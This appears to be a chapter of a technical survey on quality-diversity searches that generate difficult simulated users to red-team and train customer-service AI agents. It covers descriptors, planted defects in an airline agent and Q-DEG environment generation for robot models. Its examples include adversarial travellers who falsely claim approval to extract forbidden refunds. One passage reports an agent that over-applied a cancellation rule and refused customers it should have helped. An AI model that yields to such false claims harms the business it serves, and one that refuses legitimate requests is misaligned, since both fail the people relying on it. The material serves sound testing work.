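If a failure depends on a dimension that no descriptor records, the search may find it scattered across the grid or miss it entirely. Suppose a developer sorts simulated travellers into nine cells, by three manners and three levels of detail, but the agent fails only when a traveller changes her request after the agent has agreed to it. If one persona in twenty does this and the search tries 20 personas per cell, each cell has a 64% chance of including one. The failure will appear in about six of the nine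 cells, and the developer may conclude that the agent is bad with customers in general. If only one persona in a thousand does it, the search has a 16% chance of including one among its 180 personas. The alignment of the bottles in the joystick experiment was also a dimension that no descriptor recorded.

When two personas in the same cell expose different weaknesses, the search keeps only the one that causes failures more often. Suppose two impatient travellers who claim an earlier approval fall in the same cell. The first mentions a phone call yesterday, and the agent believes her and cancels the ticket in eight of ten rollouts. The second says a colleague approved the refund because she booked within 24 hours, and the agent miscounts the hours and cancels in six of ten. The search keeps the first traveller and discards the second. If the same thing happens with patient and hostile travellers,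 the search will have found the counting error three times, but the finished archive won't include it.

Storing several users per cell, as RainbowPlus does with prompts, helps only if the users aren't all versions of the traveller with the phone call. An easier remedy is to save every persona that caused a failure, whether or not it was the best in its cell, and retest them all after fixing the first fault.

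Descriptor ranges that are too coarse can hide the conditions under which a failure occurs. Suppose one descriptor is the share of the booking details that a traveller gives in her first message, and the agent invents missing details when that share is below 10%. If the only two ranges are below and above half, a traveller who gives 5% of the details shares a cell with one who gives 45%. The first may become the cell's elite, but the cell is labelled "less than half", so a developer who tries to reproduce the failure with a traveller who gives 40% will not see it.

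Very narrow ranges cause the opposite problem. A hundred ranges and three manners make 300 cells, so the 960 personas in the earlier 48-cell search would average about three per cell. That is too few for much competition, and the same fault could fill 30 cells. Retesting each elite with 20 rollouts would take up to 6,000 conversations, compared with 960 for the 48-cell grid. Adding descriptors also multiplies the number of cells. Adding one with four values to the 48-cell grid would make 192 cells, with an average of five personas in each.

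This is consistent with partition testing, where splitting a cell never lowers the chance of finding a failure if the new cells get their proportional share of the tests. That splitting stops when every cell has one test, whereas a quality-diversity search needs several attempts per cell to be more than a labeled random sample.

A simulator may be unable to portray some users and may portray others as stereotypes. If it can't stay angry, the agent may succeed with every traveller in the angry row only because none of them was angry. Measured descriptors would reveal this, since the row would stay empty. Stereotypes are harder to detect because the behavior matches the label. Suppose a model asked to simulate older travellers makes 95% of them confused, while only 20% of real older travellers are. If the agent fails 40% of the time with confused travellers and 10% of the time with others,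 its average failure rate would be 38.5% with the simulated older travellers and 16% with real ones.

The developer would then blame age for a problem caused by confusion. The search would also rarely try an older traveller who knows the fare rules well and quotes one that the airline has since changed, so it could easily miss any fault that this traveller would expose. The risk is greater with descriptors such as age and nationality than with "gives one fact per message", which a program can check and which doesn't prompt the model to invent a character.

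Sorting the same users again with other descriptors can reduce some of these problems. *Interactive Constrained MAP-Elites* (Alvarez, Dahlskog and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool for designing rooms in a dungeon game that uses this kind of re-sorting. The designer picks two of seven descriptors, such as a room's symmetry or how hard it is to survive, and can change the pair or the width of the ranges at any time. The algorithm then moves the rooms it already has into the new cells. A developer could do the same with saved transcripts from simulated users, which takes much less computation than running new conversations. Re-sorting can separate weaknesses that had shared a cell and reveal patterns along a neglected dimension, but it can't add users the search never tried.

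### Aligned and unaligned descriptors

Descriptors also affect whether the search finds strong solutions. In *Confronting The Challenge Of Quality Diversity*, Pugh, Soros and colleagues (2015) showed that the performance of quality-diversity algorithms depends on how well the descriptor is aligned with fitness. When the two are aligned, searching for new descriptor values tends to lead to fitter solutions. Their experiments used a fairly easy maze, and *Quality Diversity* extends them to two much harder ones.

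A simulated robot has to drive through each maze to a goal. Its fitness during the search depends on how close it ends up to the goal in a straight line. This measure is deceptive because a robot in a dead end beside the goal scores well even though it would have to turn back to reach the goal.

The experiments compare two descriptors. The first is the robot's final position, which is aligned with fitness because a search that keeps finding new final positions will eventually find one at the goal. The second is the direction the robot mostly faced in each fifth of its run, which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 cells, since there are four directions and five periods. This descriptor is unaligned with fitness because a search could fill every cell without any robot reaching the goal.

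Pugh and colleagues wanted a good robot for every pattern of directions, so they computed the QD-score on the direction grid, whichever descriptor guided the search. They tested 15 combinations of algorithm and descriptor, with 20 runs in each maze.

In the easy maze, searching by direction worked well in most runs. But three of the 20 MAP-Elites runs scored only 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000 out of a possible 1,024,000. All three had filled every cell of the archive, but many of their elites had just driven around inside the dead end, facing a different sequence of directions each time.

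In the two harder mazes, the searches guided only by direction made less progress toward the goal than a single-objective search for fitness. In the hardest maze, only one of them reached the goal, with two solutions across all 20 runs. Every method that used final position, alone or with direction, made more progress than the single-objective search. In the hardest maze, searching by final position also gave a higher QD-score on the direction grid than searching by direction did. A developer who wants variety in one descriptor may therefore get more of it by searching partly for variety in another.

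The most reliable method used both descriptors. It was among the best in all three mazes, and in the hardest one it reached high scores sooner than the best method that used final position alone. One version of MAP-Elites in the study keeps a separate grid for each descriptor instead of combining them in one. It selects the same number of parents from each grid and considers every new solution for both.

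In the refund task, manner is probably an unaligned descriptor. A search could find travellers with every manner without getting a single forbidden refund. An aligned descriptor would record how far the agent went toward the mistake:

- It refused at once.
- It offered to check for an exception.
- It agreed to cancel but then reconsidered.
- It cancelled the ticket.

Under τ-bench's scoring rule, a traveller who nearly gets her refund and one the agent refuses immediately both have a fitness of zero. A grid with these four cells would keep the near miss as a possible parent. Combining it with a 48-cell grid of goals, styles and tactics would make 192 cells, but keeping it separate would add only four.

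Nobody appears to have tested this with simulated users, and the mazes differ from conversations in important ways. The searches in the harder mazes ran a million trials each, and positions in a maze form a continuous space in which a small step leads to a nearby place. A descriptor can also be too closely aligned with failure. If the descriptor were the failure rate itself, the archive would only rank users by difficulty, without showing how they differ. PPol's archive comes close to this because its fitness is an average of its two descriptors.

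*Quality Diversity* suggests testing whether an aligned descriptor is necessary by running a single-objective search several times. If the search succeeds consistently, the problem is easy enough that one unaligned descriptor may be enough. Xie and colleagues' searches lowered every agent's average score, so finding a difficult user seems fairly easy. Aligned descriptors are more likely to matter for faults that occur only after an unusual sequence of events.

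### Planted defects in an airline agent

*Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (Yadav, 2026) tested how descriptors affect what an archive can detect. Yadav planted known defects in a τ²-bench agent and checked whether a set of tests detected that the agent had become worse.

A language model generated the tests from the airline policy and the descriptions of the agent's tools. It listed 30 requirements, invented 8 personas and wrote three scenarios for each requirement: a routine request, an edge case and a case that is adversarial but benign. The 90 scenarios fill a 30 × 3 grid, and each uses one of the personas. This grid is an archive built without a search for difficulty, since the generator kept every scenario it wrote. The unaltered agent passed 88% of them. It passed 50% of the benchmark's 50 hand-written airline tasks, which Yadav used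 for comparison.

Yadav then altered the agent in seven ways and ran every test once on each version. Yadav decided before the experiment that a set of tests would count as detecting a defect if its overall pass rate fell by more than 0.10 and the 95% confidence interval for the change excluded zero. The table shows the results for the 90 generated scenarios. A scenario counts as covered if it was written for the altered requirement or if its grading names the affected tool or action.

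| Defect | Scenarios covered | Largest possible drop | Drop over all 90 | Drop in covered scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24-hour cancellation rule deleted | 0 | 0.00 | 0.04 | none covered |
| One "cannot" in the policy changed to "can" | 3 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Cancellation tool removed | 12 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| Setting in a tool description renamed | not traceable | – | 0.10 | – |
| Agent told always to transfer to a human | 9 | 0.10 | 0.14 (detected) | 0.11 |
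| Policy cut to its first 40% | 51 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Conversation history cut to the last four turns | not traceable | – | −0.04 | – |

The generated scenarios detected one of the seven defects, and the hand-written tasks detected none. Yadav also drew 20 random sets of 50 generated scenarios, to match the number of hand-written tasks. No defect was detected in more than half of these sets.

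The "largest possible drop" explains much of this. If *b* of the covered scenarios passed before the change, a defect that affects only covered scenarios can turn at most *b* passes into failures. Over *N* scenarios, the overall pass rate can therefore fall by at most:

ceiling = *b* / *N*

The removed cancellation tool covered 12 of the 90 scenarios, and 8 of those had passed, so the ceiling is 8/90, or about 0.09. All eight failed without the tool, but the defect still could not have reached the 0.10 threshold by itself. The pass rate fell by 0.67 in the covered scenarios but by only 0.08 over the whole grid. Of the five defects whose effects Yadav could trace to particular scenarios, four had a ceiling of 0.10 or less in both sets of tests.

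The hand-written tasks gave a more misleading result. Three tasks that needed the cancellation tool had passed, and all three failed after it was removed. Yet total passes rose from 25 to 27 out of 50, because enough unrelated tasks that had failed the first time happened to pass the second time. In the retail domain, removing a tool for exchanging items also made every task that needed it fail, while total passes rose from 20 to 21 out of 48.

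Yadav ran each of the seven hand-written cancellation tasks three more times and again found damage, but less of it. The agent without the tool passed none of its 21 attempts, and the unaltered agent passed only 3, all on the same task. The drop in the share of tasks covered shrank from 0.43 to 0.14, so two of the three original passes had been lucky.

The argument about ceilings depends on the 0.10 threshold, which is a convention. With a threshold of 0.05, only the deleted rule would still have too low a ceiling. But the lower threshold would have added just one detection, the renamed setting, because the other results were too uncertain. A high ceiling doesn't guarantee detection either. More than half of the scenarios covered the missing part of the shortened policy, but the pass rate hardly changed.

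The same problem arises when a developer compares the average fitness of an archive of simulated users before and after a change to the agent. In a grid of 48 filled cells, a repair that cuts one elite's failure rate from 0.75 to zero lowers the average by less than 0.02. It makes more sense to compare each cell with its own earlier result, as Yadav recommends.

Yadav's scores for covered scenarios rely on knowing which part of the agent changed, which developers may not know. Relying on this is reasonable after a deliberate edit to a tool. Without that knowledge, a developer would have to check all 30 requirements, and with a 5% chance of a false alarm for each, one or two would seem worse on average even if the agent were the same. Each requirement also has only three scenarios, so running each one once gives little evidence about any single requirement. Yadav defined these scores after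 seeing the overall results.

### Defects with no cell

The deleted 24-hour rule shows how a gap in the descriptors can hide a fault completely. Every cell of the generated grid was full, but the 30 requirements did not include that rule, so there was no cell for it. On thirteen hand-written tasks that involved the rule, the agent's pass rate rose by 0.31 after the deletion. According to Yadav, the original agent had applied the rule too broadly and refused customers it should have helped. An overall pass rate combines such accidental improvements with the real damage.

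The instruction to transfer every customer to a human had no suitable descriptor either. The grid recorded each scenario's subject, while this defect changed the agent's behavior on every subject. It raised the share of hand-written airline conversations with a transfer from 36% to 84%, but only 9 of the 90 generated scenarios mentioned transfers in their requirement or grading. In retail, no hand-written or generated test did.

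This was nevertheless the only defect that the generated airline scenarios detected. In retail, the hand-written tasks detected it with a drop of 0.17, although the ceiling computed from their coverage was zero. That ceiling applies only to effects inside the covered scenarios, and this defect also did damage in many others. The overall average is the better measure for such widespread damage, because looking only at the covered scenarios would have made the defect harder to see.

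The type of grading also mattered. When only the automatic database check counted, the airline pass rate fell by 0.07 and the retail rate didn't fall at all. When a language model judged the transcripts, the rates fell by 0.22 and 0.20, respectively. An agent that transfers everyone passes the database check whenever the correct outcome is an unchanged database. In the refund task, for example, the reservation would still be there. No choice of descriptors can reveal a failure that the fitness score doesn't count. But the judge is not a reliable replacement, because it agreed with the database check on 75% of airline verdicts, with a kappa of only 0.21.

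Yadav also examined whether more variety in the existing descriptors would help find defects. A set of 30 routine requests detected none of the seven defects. Twenty random sets of 30 scenarios, which mixed routine requests, edge cases and adversarial scenarios, detected a defect in six of 140 attempts (20 sets × 7 defects). Five of those six detections were for the forced transfers, probably because edge cases and adversarial scenarios gave the agent more occasions to transfer someone. The mixed sets also covered different requirements from the routine set, so the kind of scenario may not fully explain the difference.

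The results for personas are harder to interpret:

| Number of personas | Scenarios in each set | Detections in 140 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 2 |
| 2 | 23 | 6 |
| 4 | 45 | 22 |
| 8 | 50 | 11 |

Detections rose with the number of personas up to four, then fell by half. But the sets with more personas also contained more scenarios, so their size alone could explain the rise. The 140 attempts are also much weaker evidence than 140 independent experiments, because the repeated draws reused the same conversations. Yadav concludes only that adding personas does not steadily improve detection. Since the generator didn't choose the personas for their difficulty, the result also doesn't show whether varied personas from a quality-diversity search would help.

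The study is small. Its single author tested one agent model, and the same model also played the customers and judged the transcripts, so all three may share blind spots. Each type of defect had one example per domain, and the retail tests included only two of the seven types. With one run per scenario, the confidence intervals for the hand-written tasks extended about 0.15 on either side, more than the drop they were meant to detect. More runs would be affordable, because the 1,120 airline conversations cost only $3.17 to simulate and judge. The ceiling follows from arithmetic, but the estimate of how often real defects fall below it depends on this small sample.

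### Descriptors based on what the agent does

Yadav proposes adding behavioral descriptors, which are measured from the agent's own actions. The simplest come from the list of actions available to the agent. One might record whether the agent called the cancellation tool, and another whether the conversation ended with a change to the database, a refusal or a transfer. A program can read these from the log without a judge. With such descriptors, the forced transfers would have had their own cell in both domains. Yadav also suggests forming cells by clustering similar sequences of tool calls, but tested neither idea.

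The ceiling on how much a defect can lower the overall pass rate still applies, and the developer can compute it from conversations with the unaltered agent. If the agent transfers a customer in 2 of 90 scenarios, a defect that affects only transfers can lower the pass rate by at most about 0.02. A search would therefore have to look for users who cause the agent to take its rarer actions.

A change in how often the agent takes an action also isn't necessarily a fault. An agent that starts refusing more refunds may have become too strict, or it may have stopped accepting false approvals. The developer can use the descriptor to choose which conversations to read, but still needs grading to determine which of them went wrong.

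For simulated users, these descriptors would work best alongside ones that describe the user. A grid that combines the user's tactic with the agent's final action could show a pattern that neither descriptor would show alone, such as travellers getting cancellations when they claim an earlier approval and transfers when they plead an emergency. The final action also resembles the aligned descriptors that helped in the mazes, because one of its values in the refund task, a cancellation, is the failure itself.

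## Can descriptors be learned instead of chosen by hand?

Every descriptor described so far, including the agent's final action, requires a developer to decide in advance what to record. Researchers, mostly in robotics, have tried having an algorithm learn descriptors from recordings of behavior, from people's judgments of which solutions are alike, or by testing which descriptors produce the best archive. A learned descriptor might distinguish users by something nobody thought of, such as whether a traveller changes her request after the agent has agreed to it.

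### Compressing recorded behavior

*Autonomous skill discovery with Quality-Diversity and Unsupervised Descriptors* (Cully, 2019) introduced AURORA, which learns its descriptors from a robot's sensor data. In one task, a robot arm pushes a puck around a table. A recording of 50 puck positions, with two coordinates each, would contain 100 numbers. A grid that divided each number into only two ranges would have 2¹⁰⁰ cells, so AURORA first compresses each recording into a few numbers.

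One way to do this is with an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder reduces the recording to, say, two numbers, and the decoder tries to rebuild the recording from them. Training reduces the rebuilding error, so the two numbers come to represent the main differences between recordings. AURORA works as follows:

1. Run some random robot controllers and record what happens.
2. Train the autoencoder on the recordings, and use the encoder's output as each controller's descriptors.
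3. Mutate a controller, test the copy and encode its recording. Keep the copy if its descriptors are far enough from all the others. If they are close to an existing controller's, keep the fitter of the two.
4. From time to time, retrain the autoencoder on recordings from the whole collection and recompute everyone's descriptors.
5. If two controllers now have similar descriptors, keep only the fitter one. Then continue mutating.

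AURORA has no grid, because the encoder's output has no fixed range to divide into cells. A minimum distance *d* between solutions takes the place of cell width. Grillotti and Cully (2021), in *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation*, adjust this distance during the search to keep the collection near a chosen size *N*. If it currently holds *n* solutions, the update is:

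*d* ← *d* · (1 + *K*(*n* − *N*))

If the target were 48 simulated users, *K* were 0.01 and the collection held 58 users, the minimum distance would grow by 10%, and the next check would remove some users.

Grillotti and Cully tested AURORA on three simulated tasks: a robot in a maze, a six-legged walking robot and the arm with the puck. They compared it with a similar search whose hand-chosen descriptor was the final position of the robot or puck. AURORA received only an image of the scene or the puck's path, yet it covered nearly as many final positions in all three tasks. *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) also reports only a very small loss when AURORA's descriptors replace predefined ones. In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) extended unsupervised skill discovery to physical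 robots.

AURORA also found variety that the hand-chosen descriptor missed. Some runs produced ways to roll the walking robot onto its back, and the puck took more varied routes to the same place. In the puck task, however, AURORA's solutions were less fit on average than those found with the hand-chosen descriptor when sorted by final position.

These tasks suited AURORA because each recording contained everything needed to work out the final position. A transcript of a refund conversation may leave out facts that matter, such as whether a traveller's claim of earlier approval was true.

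### Asking people which users are alike

An encoder has no information about which differences a developer cares about. Quality diversity through human feedback, a method Li Ding and colleagues proposed in 2023, gets this information from people. A person sees three solutions and says whether the second or the third is more like the first. Training adjusts the descriptors to match these answers.

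Suppose traveller A says she got an approval by phone, B says she got one by email, and C pleads a family emergency. A developer judges that A is more like B than C. If *D* is the distance between two travellers' descriptors and *m* is a margin, the training error for this answer is:

error = max(0, *D*(A, B) − *D*(A, C) + *m*)

If A is 0.9 from B and 0.6 from C, a margin of 0.2 gives an error of 0.5. Training might move B to within 0.3 of A and C to 0.8 from A, which would reduce the error to zero. After many such answers, travellers who seem alike to the developer compete with one another, even if their wording differs.

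The learned descriptors depend on the question developers are asked. If they are asked which travellers tell similar stories, the archive will be organised by story. It would be more useful to ask which two failures the same repair would prevent, but that is hard to judge from transcripts, as the modest agreement between people in AlphaDiana suggests. If a developer needs six minutes to read three transcripts and answer, 500 answers take 50 hours. A language model could answer instead, but the archive may then reflect the model's measure of similarity rather than the developer's.

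### Searching over the descriptors themselves

The other option is to try many sets of descriptors and keep those that produce good archives. In *On the Use of Feature-Maps and Parameter Control for Improved Quality-Diversity Meta-Evolution*, Bossens and Tarapore (2021) did this for a simulated robot arm with eight joints. They wanted an archive of movements that would still reach many places after the arm was damaged.

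Bossens and Tarapore began with 14 hand-chosen measurements, such as the position of the arm's tip and the angles between joints. They compared three kinds of feature maps, which are functions that turn these 14 numbers into four descriptors. The selection map picks four of the measurements, the linear map takes weighted sums of them, and the non-linear map is a small neural network.

An outer search proposes five feature maps at a time. For each one, it re-sorts saved movements into a new archive, runs MAP-Elites for a few generations and scores the archive as a whole. It then proposes new maps similar to those that scored best. To score an archive, it takes a tenth of the movements, applies 16 kinds of damage to the arm and adds up the distances between the places the arm reaches. The final test used a different kind of damage.

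| Feature map | Archive score during the search | Targets reached after new damage |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | about 2,700 | 26% |
| Linear | about 1,000 | 59% |
| Non-linear | about 14,600 | 79% |

The best of four hand-chosen descriptor sets reached 61% of the targets, so learning the descriptors helped only with the non-linear map. The archive scores exaggerate the non-linear map's advantage because they add up distances over all pairs of movements. The non-linear archives held about three times as many movements as the linear ones, and so about nine times as many pairs.

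Of the three maps, only the selection map keeps the descriptors' original names, and it did worst in the final test. It had scored higher than the linear map during the search, but Bossens and Tarapore found that the measurements it selected suited only the damage used during the search. A developer who chose descriptors for simulated users by how well they revealed a few known defects could make the same mistake.

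The full search took 100 million evaluations, which would cost about $11 million if each were a conversation at 11 cents. But a developer could test descriptors on saved conversations. There are only 969 ways to choose three of PPol's 19 features, so a program could sort the same transcripts in all 969 ways and count how many planted defects at least one elite exposes in each. The developer could then use a separate set of planted defects to check whether the chosen features also work for faults they were not selected to find.

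### Describing a test by the agent's internal response

A test can also be described by its effect on the system being tested. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this for models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. Its method, Q-DEG, changes 25 numbers that set the positions of objects, the camera, the lighting and the color of the table, to look for environments in which a particular model often fails to pick up and place an object.

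Q-DEG runs the model four times in each environment and records the activity of its last hidden layer just before the model chooses its first movement. Each recording is a list of 1,000 to 4,000 numbers, depending on the model. Q-DEG averages the four lists and reduces the result to two numbers by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. These two numbers are the descriptors, and they serve as the axes of a grid of 100 × 100 cells.

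The objective is the QD-score, where the fitness of each occupied cell is the highest failure rate found in it. An environment where all four runs fail counts as zero, because it may be impossible and because Zhao and colleagues want some successes to train on. This rule also removes many environments that are very hard but solvable. If the true failure rate is 90%, all four runs fail about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). A simulated user who makes an agent fail every time may still have a solvable task, so an integrity check would be a better filter for conversations.

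Q-DEG proposes environments using CMA-ES, which draws them from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts that distribution toward the ones that score well. An environment's score is its failure rate minus a threshold for its cell. Each threshold starts at zero and moves a tenth of the way toward any higher failure rate found in the cell. The first environment in a cell with a failure rate of 0.75 therefore scores 0.75 and raises the threshold to 0.075, so another with the same failure rate scores only 0.675. Rising thresholds push the search toward other cells. If the search gets stuck, it restarts from the hardest environment in a randomly chosen cell.

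Zhao and colleagues compared Q-DEG with random changes around the default settings and with CMA-ES rewarded only for failure. Each method had 3,200 runs per model. Q-DEG produced the most varied environments for all three models. For two models, CMA-ES found about as many difficult but possible environments as Q-DEG, though those from CMA-ES clustered around a few configurations. For π₀.₅, the most robust model, Q-DEG also found more such environments.

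They then trained each model on its own successful runs in the environments each method had found. The table shows average success rates on the default tasks and on environments held back from all three methods.

| Model | Before training | Random changes | CMA-ES | Q-DEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀-FAST | 52.2% | 49.4% | 45.5% | 56.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 61.4% | 70.1% | 64.8% | 79.2% |
| π₀.₅ | 67.2% | 68.7% | 79.1% | 80.9% |

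Q-DEG had the best average each time, but its lead over CMA-ES on π₀.₅ was small. On the environments CMA-ES had found for that model, training with CMA-ES gave a 69.2% success rate, compared with 58.0% for Q-DEG.

A descriptor based on the model's internal activity can group tests differently from one based on appearance. Two tables of different colors share a cell if the color barely affects that activity, while a small shift of the camera may put a scene in a new cell because the model processes it differently. In the refund task, the phone call and the email might produce nearly the same activity in the agent, so the two travellers would compete for the same cell. Cells defined this way could correspond more closely to the causes of failure, since a failure depends on how the agent processes the conversation.

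The study doesn't test that idea directly. Zhao and colleagues measured variety by comparing pictures of the environments with a separate image model. This avoids circularity, but it shows variety in appearance, not in causes. They also didn't run Q-DEG with any other descriptor. The experiment supports searching for variety over searching only for failure, but it can't show that internal activity is a better descriptor than, for example, camera angle.

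The agent's internal activity at the start of a conversation reflects only the traveller's opening message, while the failure may depend on her fifth. Developers who use a model through a company's interface usually can't see this activity. And since the descriptor comes from the agent, repairing the agent may move users to other cells, which makes it harder to compare each cell before and after the repair.

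### PPol's two checks

The closest evidence for simulated users comes from two extra experiments in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*. Both kept human-likeness and coverage as the archive's descriptors. The first reran the whole search but computed both scores from sentence embeddings, averaged over the user's messages, instead of PPol's 19 hand-written features.

| Features and users | Human-likeness | Coverage | Combined score |
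|---|---|---|---|
| 19 features, default simulator | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 19 features, PPol | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Embeddings, default simulator | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Embeddings, PPol | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

The final scores of 0.69 and 0.63 aren't directly comparable because they come from different scales. The version with embeddings counts only the distance from each real user to the nearest persona, because no simulator scored above zero when both distances were counted. On that easier measure, the default simulator already had a coverage of 0.46, and evolution added only 0.10. Human-likeness rose greatly with either set of features, so PPol can learn to imitate people without the hand-written list. The paper doesn't score either group of personas with the other group's features, so the two groups may behave quite differently.

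The second check tested whether PPol's difficult customers came from its starting traits, which included skepticism and frustration. A new run that began with only polite, forthcoming, trusting and patient users reached a human-likeness of 0.84 and a coverage of 0.70. The usual start reached 0.80 and 0.62, and this time both runs used the same scoring. The paper concludes that the search recovered difficult behavior from the human data.

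That is plausible, since real customers push back and personas who resemble them increase coverage. But the language model that critiques the conversations had the same instructions in both runs, and these already listed overly cooperative behavior and a lack of natural pushback as weaknesses to look for. The search was therefore guided by more than the data. Only one run is reported for each start, so the cooperative start's small advantage may be due to chance.

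Neither check measures how often the agent failed. Two equally human-like sets of personas can expose different faults, or one set can expose none. To compare the sets on this, a developer would have to run the same agent with both and count the repairs.

### What learned descriptors cost

Learned descriptors are hard to interpret. A developer can act on "the agent fails when travellers claim an earlier approval", but not on "the agent fails when the second descriptor is above 1.3". To interpret a learned descriptor, someone has to read conversations from both ends of its range and guess what it measures. Using more descriptors makes this harder, but using fewer loses information. AURORA found fewer orientations of the walking robot with two learned descriptors than with more.

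Learned descriptors also change when the autoencoder is retrained. Cully found that the collection often shrank after retraining, because controllers that had seemed different now had similar descriptors. In Grillotti and Cully's maze, repeated retraining gave very different descriptors to some robots that had finished close together. Training a new encoder from scratch on the same collection gave a more coherent map. A developer can also train a new encoder at the end of a search and then freeze it, so that later results are comparable.

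Fixing the descriptors before the search, as Q-DEG does, avoids this movement but makes the descriptors depend on the first examples. If those are conversations with cooperative simulated users, hostility may vary so little that PCA leaves it out. The search could then produce hostile travellers that the descriptors don't distinguish from cooperative ones.

PCA keeps what varies most, which may not be what causes failures. Suppose message length has a standard deviation of 20 words, and one traveller in ten claims an earlier approval. The variance is 400 for length and 0.09 for the claim (0.1 × 0.9), so the first component is almost entirely length. Rescaling both features would correct this, but ten related measures of length would still outweigh a single rare claim. For Zhao and colleagues' models, the two components kept about half of the variance in internal activity, and the discarded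 half may have contained differences that mattered for some failures.

### A descriptor made from tool calls

For a customer-service agent, the log of tool calls is a natural source for a learned descriptor. Grillotti and Cully used a similar kind of record in *Discovering Unsupervised Behaviours from Full State Trajectories*, where they gave AURORA a simulated robot's full state over time. AURORA found behaviors in which the robot moved to different positions, used its legs in different ways, or did half-rolls.

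A developer could build the descriptor as follows:

1. Write each conversation as a sequence of actions, such as "look up reservation, cancel" or "look up reservation, look up customer, transfer".
2. Count how often each action occurs and how often each action directly follows another. With 12 possible actions, this gives 12 + 144 = 156 numbers.
3. Average these numbers over a persona's rollouts, so that one unusual conversation doesn't decide where she belongs.
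4. Train an encoder on the results and reduce them to two or three descriptors.
5. Retrain the encoder a few times during the search, and file all the saved personas again each time.

The travellers with the phone call and the email would both produce "look up reservation, cancel", so they would compete and only one would be kept. A traveller who first gets the agent to search for other flights would be kept separately.

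This descriptor would also miss some differences. The agent may make the same tool calls when it cancels one ticket because it believes a false approval and another because it miscounts the 24-hour window. If it promises a cancellation but never makes it, the log may look the same as a correct refusal. Adding the agent's last message before each action could separate some of these cases. A hand-chosen descriptor for the user's tactic would keep part of the archive readable.

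Yadav's untested proposal to cluster tool calls is close to this sketch. Neither TIPER nor PPol uses tool calls to tell users apart. A first test could take little effort if a developer already has saved logs from an agent with planted defects. The developer could sort the same users into two archives, one by tool calls and one by hand-chosen descriptors, then count how many defects the elites of each archive expose.

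## How is an archive of users used to train an agent?

A developer can individually repair each fault an archive reveals, or train the agent on conversations with the archived users. With training, no one has to write a repair for each fault, but the result depends on how often the agent talks with each user and how the training method scores the conversations.

### The training loop

Training with an archive works as follows:

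1. Pick users from the archive according to a sampling rule.
2. Run conversations between these users and the current agent, and score them.
3. Update the agent.
4. Retest the archived users against the updated agent.
5. Repeat, and search for new users once the old ones rarely cause failures.

Developers commonly update the agent in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer keeps the successful conversations and trains the agent to reproduce its side of them, so a user who always makes the agent fail contributes no training data. Reinforcement learning also uses the failed conversations, because each update makes behavior that scored well more likely and behavior that scored badly less likely.

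The retest is necessary because the archive recorded each user's fitness against the old agent. The retest should include discarded users who caused failures, since one of them may now be harder for the new agent than the elite in the same cell.

Retesting the archive's elites after every update would require many more conversations. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained chat assistants by reinforcement learning for about 300 updates, with 320 conversations per update. Testing 48 elites eight times each takes 384 conversations, so retesting after every update would more than double the total. Retesting after every 20 updates would add only 6%.

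### Which users to train on

The developer can sample all cells equally often, sample each in proportion to how common its users are among real customers, or favor cells where the agent currently fails. The table shows how each rule would divide training conversations among the three cells of an invented archive.

| Traveller | Share of real customers | Agent's failure rate | Uniform | By frequency | By failure rate |
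|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a plain request | 90% | 0.05 | 33% | 90% | 4% |
| Claims an earlier approval | 8% | 0.75 | 33% | 8% | 58% |
| Buries the request in a long story | 2% | 0.50 | 33% | 2% | 38% |

Uniform sampling gives the traveller with the long story about 17 times her share among real customers, which can make the agent worse for most customers. Suppose training teaches the agent to question everyone at length. Its failure rate falls from 0.50 to 0.10 with the long story but rises from 0.05 to 0.10 with plain requests. The average failure rate falls from 43% to 32% when the three cells are weighted equally, but the rate among real customers rises from 11.5% to 15.2%.

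Sampling by frequency avoids this problem, but only 20 of every 1,000 conversations would then involve the long story, which may be too few to learn from. The developer also has to know how common each kind of user is. If the descriptors are measured, a program can estimate this by sorting transcripts of real customers into the same cells. Even then, the training users would be harder than real customers, because each elite is the most difficult user found in its cell.

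Sampling by failure rate concentrates training where the agent does badly, and the shares change as the agent improves. But a persona that makes the task impossible would keep a failure rate of 1 and take up a growing share of training, so task integrity matters even more here than in testing. A compromise is to multiply frequency by failure rate, which weights each kind of traveller by its share of the failures among real customers. In the example, the shares would be 39%, 52% and 9%. None of the training studies discussed below compares these rules.

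### Scoring conversations against a group

Suh and colleagues used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method that runs several attempts at the same prompt and scores each one against the others. *RULE* (2025), a paper on making language models forget information, writes out the calculation:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

An update makes behavior with a positive advantage more likely and behavior with a negative advantage less likely. This works if the attempts differ only in what the agent did. If they also differ in persona, an attempt with a harder user gets a lower advantage even when the agent behaves just as well.

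Suppose a group contains four refund conversations, two with a patient traveller and two with a traveller who falsely claims an approval. A judge scores each from 0 to 10. The last column compares each conversation only with the other one with the same traveller.

| Traveller | Score | Advantage in the mixed group | Advantage with the same traveller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 9 | +1.34 | +1 |
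| Patient | 7 | +0.45 | −1 |
| Claims an approval | 5 | −0.45 | +1 |
| Claims an approval | 3 | −1.34 | −1 |

In the mixed group, the update discourages the agent's better handling of the false approval and encourages its worse handling of the patient traveller. Over many groups these errors should partly cancel, because the better response to each traveller still gets the higher advantage. But the difference in advantage between the two responses to the false approval shrinks from 2 to about 0.9, and the traveller's difficulty adds noise.

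Suh and colleagues' remedy was to give all five conversations in a group the same persona. They drew each group's persona at random, with equal probability. With groups of five, a developer could use every elite in a 48-cell archive for one group in a total of 240 conversations.

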